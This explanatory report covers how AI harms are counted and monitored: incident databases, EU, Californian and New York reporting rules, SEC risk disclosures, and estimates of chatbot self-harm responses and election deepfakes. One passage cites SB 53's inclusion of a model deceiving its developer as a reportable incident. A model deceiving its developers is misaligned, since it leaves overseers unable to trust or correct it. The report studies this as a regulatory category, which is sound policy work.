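Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Differences at each filter multiply. Suppose that a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic harms would get in, but only 1.6% of the diffuse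 ones. If the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many dramatic harms as diffuse ones.

The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident can also exclude slow harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), a blog post by the database's editors, calls the definition "eventy". Under the current guide, editors should file a study that finds only an aggregate pattern as an "issue", not an incident. A study proving that AI-generated posts led 10,000 unidentified people to refuse a vaccine would therefore probably not count as an incident, unless the study concerned one identifiable campaign.

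Under the guide, political AI content is also not an incident just because it is misleading or offensive. Editors look for a specific use with a documented bad consequence. Most of the 220 AI advertisements that researchers had identified in the American midterms by October 2026 would probably not qualify.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the resulting gap. It classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the three databases, by the harm each did to society, and assigns none to the category for erosion of trust in public information. Each incident could have only one such category, so some damage to trust may be filed under another. But the paper also points out that harms which build up in private rarely produce a discrete event to report.

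Trends in the databases are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, and treats them as a record of media coverage. Growth in the synthetic media theme could reflect more fakes or more attention from journalists.

### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

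- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The company that provides the system must report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how their providers can meet the article's requirements.

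California's SB 53 uses a much narrower term, "critical safety incident". It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled frontier model (one of the most powerful models), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

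| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Original start date was August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
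| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Begins in January 2027 |

The reports go to public authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish them. Researchers will therefore have to keep relying mainly on databases built from news reports.

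### One deepfake under each definition

Suppose an anonymous account posts a recording two days before a national election in an EU country. The recording uses a cloned voice to make a candidate seem to admit to fraud. The candidate denies it, complains to the police and loses by 8,000 votes. The table applies each definition to this recording and assumes that the American laws also cover it.

| Definition | Does the recording qualify? | Reason |
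|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Someone used it against a real candidate, with damage to reputation and an official complaint |
| OECD monitor | Probably | A language model could classify it as a harm to rights or communities, or as a hazard |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes | It was sudden and public, and could cause harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not | A general voice-cloning tool is not a high-risk system |
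| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | The tool may not use a covered model, and the provider would have to link it to a breach of fundamental rights |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Nobody died or lost control of a model, and a changed vote is not property damage |

Article 73 would cover the tool if a company had built it to influence voters, because the Act lists systems intended for that purpose as high-risk.

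None of the databases would require evidence that the recording changed a vote, so the recording's entry would be much the same if the candidate had won. The reporting laws would probably exclude the recording even if someone could prove that it decided the election. If Article 55 did apply, the provider would have 15 days after learning of its model's involvement to report a breach of fundamental rights. A company that found out on the day of the post could therefore report almost two weeks after the polls closed and still meet the deadline.

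### Risk assessments that need no incident

The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to platform data, also requires large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include foreseeable harm to elections and public health. The companies must then reduce the risks they find, for example by labelling deepfakes or changing how they recommend posts. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

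Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform has to consider whether its design would let a fake recording spread two days before a vote, even if no such recording has appeared. Showing that no single post did any harm doesn't excuse it from this duty. In December 2024, soon after Romania's court annulled the presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks. The Commission did not first have to show that TikTok videos had changed anyone's vote.

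These assessments are weak because the companies write them and choose most of the methods. A platform can describe a risk to elections without estimating how many people saw false content or how it affected them. The duties also don't cover a company that makes a voice-cloning tool but doesn't run a large platform.

### What companies tell investors

American securities law creates another public record of AI risks. It requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose in their filings risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies mention in these filings the kinds of harm that appear in the incident databases.

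The researchers combined the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They used language models to sort the incidents into 24 types of risk, along with AI-related passages in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the earlier or later filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

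| Type of incident | Matched incidents | Share whose risk type a company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

The social system harms include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. One example is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Across all AI incidents, the share with no matching risk disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share was still 96% in incidents since 2024.

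The gap also appears within a single company. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. A passenger injured by a car can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a less reliable news environment. The explanation also fits fraud, which is well suited to the databases. Even so, 42% of fraud incidents had no matching disclosure, and most involved someone else misusing a company's system, so the loss fell mainly on the victims.

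Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings, or 1.7%. A single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, so leaving it out is not necessarily concealment. The figure also excludes companies that were not registered with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The study provides good evidence about what companies disclose but very little about what AI caused. It takes its incidents from databases that record allegations, and it uses a language model to determine which company's system was involved. A match shows only that a filing mentioned the same type of risk, not that it described the incident. The study has no data on costs, so it can't distinguish an undisclosed harm that cost the company nothing from one whose cost the company didn't mention. The 2% therefore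 can't be used to estimate how much AI has damaged public debate. It is a share of the social harms that the databases included, and they probably left out the most diffuse ones.

### Near misses

Researchers disagree about whether near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, should count as incidents. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, and so does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which notes that there was no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025. SB 53 includes one kind of event that comes before any harm, a model deceiving its developer.

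The case for including near misses comes from fields such as aviation, where reports of them reveal dangers before anyone dies. Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable system in wide use for AI. Counting near misses would create more work for companies and the officials who review their reports.

A near miss is easy to recognize in a scam. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a criminal who uses a cloned voice to request a bank transfer, which an employee stops just before the money leaves the account. Near misses are harder to identify in an election because there is no visible moment when the harm is about to happen. If a platform removes a fake after 5,000 people have heard it, calling this a near miss means judging that the fake would have changed the result if it had stayed up. That requires an estimate of its effect on votes, which is as hard to make for a near miss as for an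 actual harm.

### Counting one harm spread across many people

Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of how to count incidents when one model harms many people, or does so through many separate products. Suppose the fake recording in the example turned 1,000 voters against the candidate. An editor could count one incident for the recording or 1,000 for the changed votes. A rule that required an identifiable victim for each changed vote would give zero, because nobody could identify those voters, just as nobody could identify the excess case among the town's 21 vaccine refusals.

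The AI Incident Database usually treats a coordinated campaign as one incident. It may therefore record 500 fake videos from a single group as one incident, but 30 videos from ten unconnected people as ten.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the topic, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, a language model estimated that 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. The estimate was this high because two of the entries described large groups of users or chatbots rather than individual cases.

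Some researchers want companies to report every incident, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues cite *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) for the argument that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Reporting every incident would help with harms made up of many small events, such as thousands of minor scams. It would help less with changes in belief, where there may be no separate events to report.

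What counts as one incident can also decide whether a law applies. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. If a chatbot's false medical advice killed 120 people in separate conversations, the deaths would exceed that threshold only if a regulator counted them as a single incident.

The EU's threshold of a single death avoids that problem but still requires a link between the AI system and a particular death. If the advice raised the death rate among users by half and never saved anyone, each death among them would have a one-in-three chance of being due to it. The AI Act doesn't specify whether a one-in-three chance counts as a "reasonable likelihood".

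## Monitoring harm without proving each case

A safety agency can find out whether a kind of harm is becoming more common without deciding what caused each case. Road safety agencies do this when they compare crashes per million miles from one year to the next. Doing the same for AI is harder because incident databases show how many events people reported but not how often people used AI.

### What a rising count can mean

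The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that people have a million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that one in 1,000 causes harm, and that a database records 1% of the harms, or 10 incidents. The next year, the number of conversations triples, the share that cause harm halves, and a famous lawsuit makes journalists twice as likely to report each case. The database now records 30 incidents, three times as many as before, although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm and total harm has risen by only 50%.

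Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these factors:

1. Write a monitoring question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe.
2. Estimate the number of harms and the amount of exposure in two periods. Exposure here means opportunities for harm, such as conversations or miles driven.
3. Grade the evidence for each estimate.
4. Compare how fast harm and exposure grew, and classify the result.

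The evidence falls into four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports that manufacturers must file. Tier 2 combines several partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic. Tier 3 is a range from experts. If the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the estimate is Tier 4 and the analyst gives no figure.

The comparison in the last step is

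change in harm per exposure = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) / (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either direction is too uncertain, the question is "Unclassifiable".

Comparing two periods removes any error that stays the same. If a source misses 90% of harms in both years, the ratio between the two years' counts is still right. But if the share it misses changes, as in the lawsuit example, the ratio is wrong too.

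The method works well for self-driving cars, because American manufacturers must report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as Mitigating, with a weight of 91%.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is the number of times a year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

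In the AI Incident Database, full matches rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the 12 entries from 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarized a wider problem. Two of those summaries account for nearly all of the increase in estimated events. One came from an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which is not a count of bad responses. The increase is therefore very weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

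Mengesha and colleagues used the database only as a lower limit and built their main estimate from other sources:

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
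3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is Mitigating, with medium confidence. Chatbots became safer per conversation, but so many more people used them that the number of bad responses still grew.

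To measure the uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. This gave weights of 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. Their formulas imply that conversations became safer in about 82% of the simulations. The Mitigating weight is lower than that because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the simulations disagree about the direction.

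The inputs are weaker than these percentages make them appear. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every month of both years. Estimated exposure therefore tripled only because the number of users grew, and the method could not detect whether distressed people had become more likely to turn to chatbots.

The rates of bad responses are a bigger problem. They come from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and the company warns that they don't represent ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The trend would still hold if both were too high by the same proportion, but the size of the improvement is also in doubt. The test rates fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%, whereas clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer bad ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, the main model in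 2024.

If the clinicians' figure is right and the October model was the year's only improvement, the share of bad responses fell by about a fifth in 2025 rather than by nearly half. With the same uncertainty factors, the method would then give Unclassifiable a weight of about 70%.

The estimate also covers only what chatbots wrote. Nobody knows how many of these conversations led to self-harm, or how many people would have harmed themselves without a chatbot.

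### The same steps for election deepfakes

Deliberate harms are harder to monitor because attackers don't report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but they had no usable figure for how many people the scammers had approached with deepfakes, so the result was Unclassifiable.

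For elections, a monitoring question might be how many Americans change their vote in each national election because they saw a deepfake of a candidate in the month before it. The obvious comparison is between 2024 and 2026.

Exposure to deepfakes probably rose, since known spending on AI-generated political advertisements grew. But many of those advertisements were not deepfakes. The spending figures also leave out fakes that spread for free, and view counts don't make up for that omission.

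The estimate of harm fails completely. Nobody files a complaint about a changed vote, and voters may not know what changed their minds, so the estimate has to rely on expert judgement. When 12 experts estimated how much of a video's survey effect would persist in real viewing, their answers differed by a factor of 60. If the size of the audience is also uncertain by a factor of two, the range exceeds a factor of 100, and the framework's rule is to abstain.

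Comparing the two elections would not remove the errors either. A presidential race and a midterm have different candidates and voters, so there is little reason to expect the same bias in both.

It would be easier to find out how many adults saw at least one deepfake of a candidate, or how many still believed it a week later. A survey combined with records of people's screens could measure both. Exposure and belief come before any effect on voting, so measuring them wouldn't show whether anyone voted differently.

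### What drug-safety monitoring offers

Drug regulators also have to learn from reports that can't prove a cause. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety manual, *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), distinguishes whether a vaccine can cause an event from whether it did so in a particular patient, much as courts distinguish general from specific causation. The manual notes that the second question often can't be answered definitively.

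Reviewers therefore grade cases instead of accepting or rejecting them. A widely used scale comes from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The table is based on the summary in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

| Grade | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug fits. If necessary, the event returns when the patient takes the drug again |
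| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

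Trained reviewers apply the scale fairly consistently. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), pairs of experts graded 48 suspected drug reactions from South African hospitals. Both experts in a pair chose the same grade in 34 cases. Kappa was 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Only 8 of the 96 grades were "certain". Agreement doesn't show that the grades were right, since both experts could make the same mistake.

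An AI incident database could use a similar scale. If a man sends money during a call that uses a clone of his daughter's voice, "probable" seems fair. A claim that a deepfake changed someone's vote would rarely get above "possible", because other explanations nearly always exist and nobody can repeat the election without the fake.

The greater benefit of drug monitoring comes after the reports arrive. Regulators look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new link, and then test it in a study that counts everyone who took the drug, not only those who became ill. They need to compare the result with the background rate. If 100 million people use a chatbot, and people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 10,000 users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect.

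Some signals turn out to be real. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998 after trials had found no statistically significant serious side effects. Some vaccinated infants then developed a bowel obstruction. Investigators found that the risk of obstruction was higher among vaccinated infants, and in October 1999 the government's advisory committee stopped recommending the vaccine.

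Other signals are false alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a review in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which include the weight-loss treatment Wegovy. Individual trials had too few cases to give a clear answer, so the agency combined data from 91 trials covering 107,910 patients. It also compared self-harm among 2.2 million people who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another diabetes drug. Neither analysis found an increased risk, and in January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts (FDA, 2026).

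Research on chatbots and mental health is still at the stage of collecting reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. They often described delusions that the chatbot seemed to confirm. The researchers call this "preliminary signal detection", because people volunteered their accounts and nobody verified them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines, to mental health harms from AI.

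### Where the analogy fails

Exposure to a false post is harder to measure than exposure to a vaccine, because vaccines come in standard doses and clinics usually record who received them. One person may scroll past the post while another watches it ten times and argues about it for a week.

A drug also mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas a post can affect people who never see it. And unlike a pill, a chatbot changes with every update, so the model tested in a two-year study may no longer be available when the study ends.

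The outcomes also differ in whether they can be diagnosed. WHO tells reviewers not to assess a case until it has a valid diagnosis. A doctor can diagnose a bowel obstruction, but no test can identify a vote that a deepfake changed. Drug-style monitoring therefore suits mental health and fraud much better than elections.

Regulators can make drug companies share safety data with independent researchers. Parikh and colleagues note that AI companies still control most of the data needed to study their products, and propose mandatory data sharing and registries of AI exposure.

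### Preparing to measure before the event

Many attributions fail because nobody collected the necessary data in time. Five proposals would help, though they differ greatly in cost and in how likely companies are to accept them.

A standing panel would record what a representative group of people see and survey them regularly, so researchers would already have answers from before a fake appeared. The main cost comes from the panel's size. Measuring the effect of a little-seen video precisely would take nearly 80,000 people, and surveying them twice at $10 each time would cost $1.6 million, before recruitment and software. The US National Science Foundation has put almost $16 million into one of the smaller versions that already exist, the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, where volunteers install tracking software. Volunteers can consent for themselves, but not for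 the friends whose messages appear on their screens. Adding questions about AI to existing national health surveys would be cheaper. Parikh and colleagues think this would cost little, but they caution that people misreport their own digital habits.

A holdout group is a random set of users from whom a platform withholds a feature, such as AI-generated videos in the feed. Twitter created one when it introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, keeping 1% of users on a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used that group to show that the algorithm gave the mainstream right more reach than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

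The comparison has to run for a long time, or it can miss effects that outlast their cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with a temporary campaign for a social cause on a platform. The recommendation algorithm learned from users' responses, and their feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended.

A holdout is easy for a platform to run, but its precision depends on the outcome data. If a platform has 10 million users in a country, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. If researchers could match all of them to turnout records, the 95% confidence interval for an effect on turnout would be about ±0.3 percentage points. If only 2,000 answered a survey, it would be about ±2.2 points. Matching users to official records is also the most intrusive part of the design. Consent is another problem. Facebook faced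 strong criticism in 2014 for altering the emotional content of almost 700,000 users' feeds without telling them.

A holdout of scattered individuals also misses effects that spread between people. Releasing a feature region by region, in random order, would capture more of them. Companies already stagger releases, but they choose the order for legal or commercial reasons. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI launched its Sora video app first in the United States and Canada. Randomizing the order would delay launches in some profitable markets while competitors moved ahead, so few companies are likely to do it unless a regulator requires it.

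Keeping logs would help with almost any method. A platform could check each upload for a watermark or signed record and store the result with the number of different people who saw the post, by region and day. The watermarks and view counts already exist, so the extra cost should be modest. The logs would still miss content from tools that leave no mark. For chatbots, *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests secure conversation logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could consult after a serious harm.

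The privacy objection is strongest for records about individuals. A list of the political posts or health conversations each person has seen would be valuable to hackers and to governments that want to monitor their opponents. Removing names is not enough because attackers can sometimes work out whose data it is, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Regional totals are much safer and would be enough to estimate how many people saw a fake, but they would not let researchers compare the later behaviour of people who saw it with that of people who didn't.

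The least demanding proposal is to decide before an election which outcomes to measure, how large an effect would matter and which groups to compare. Without such a plan, researchers can test many outcomes and report whichever one changed. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the content had no effect. The academics who ran the 2020 deactivation experiments with Meta guarded against this by setting their threshold in advance.

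Nobody can predict what a deepfake will show, but an election authority could commission a survey of voting intentions a week before every national vote and a follow-up survey of the same people afterwards. Slovakia had no publicly known survey of this kind in 2023.
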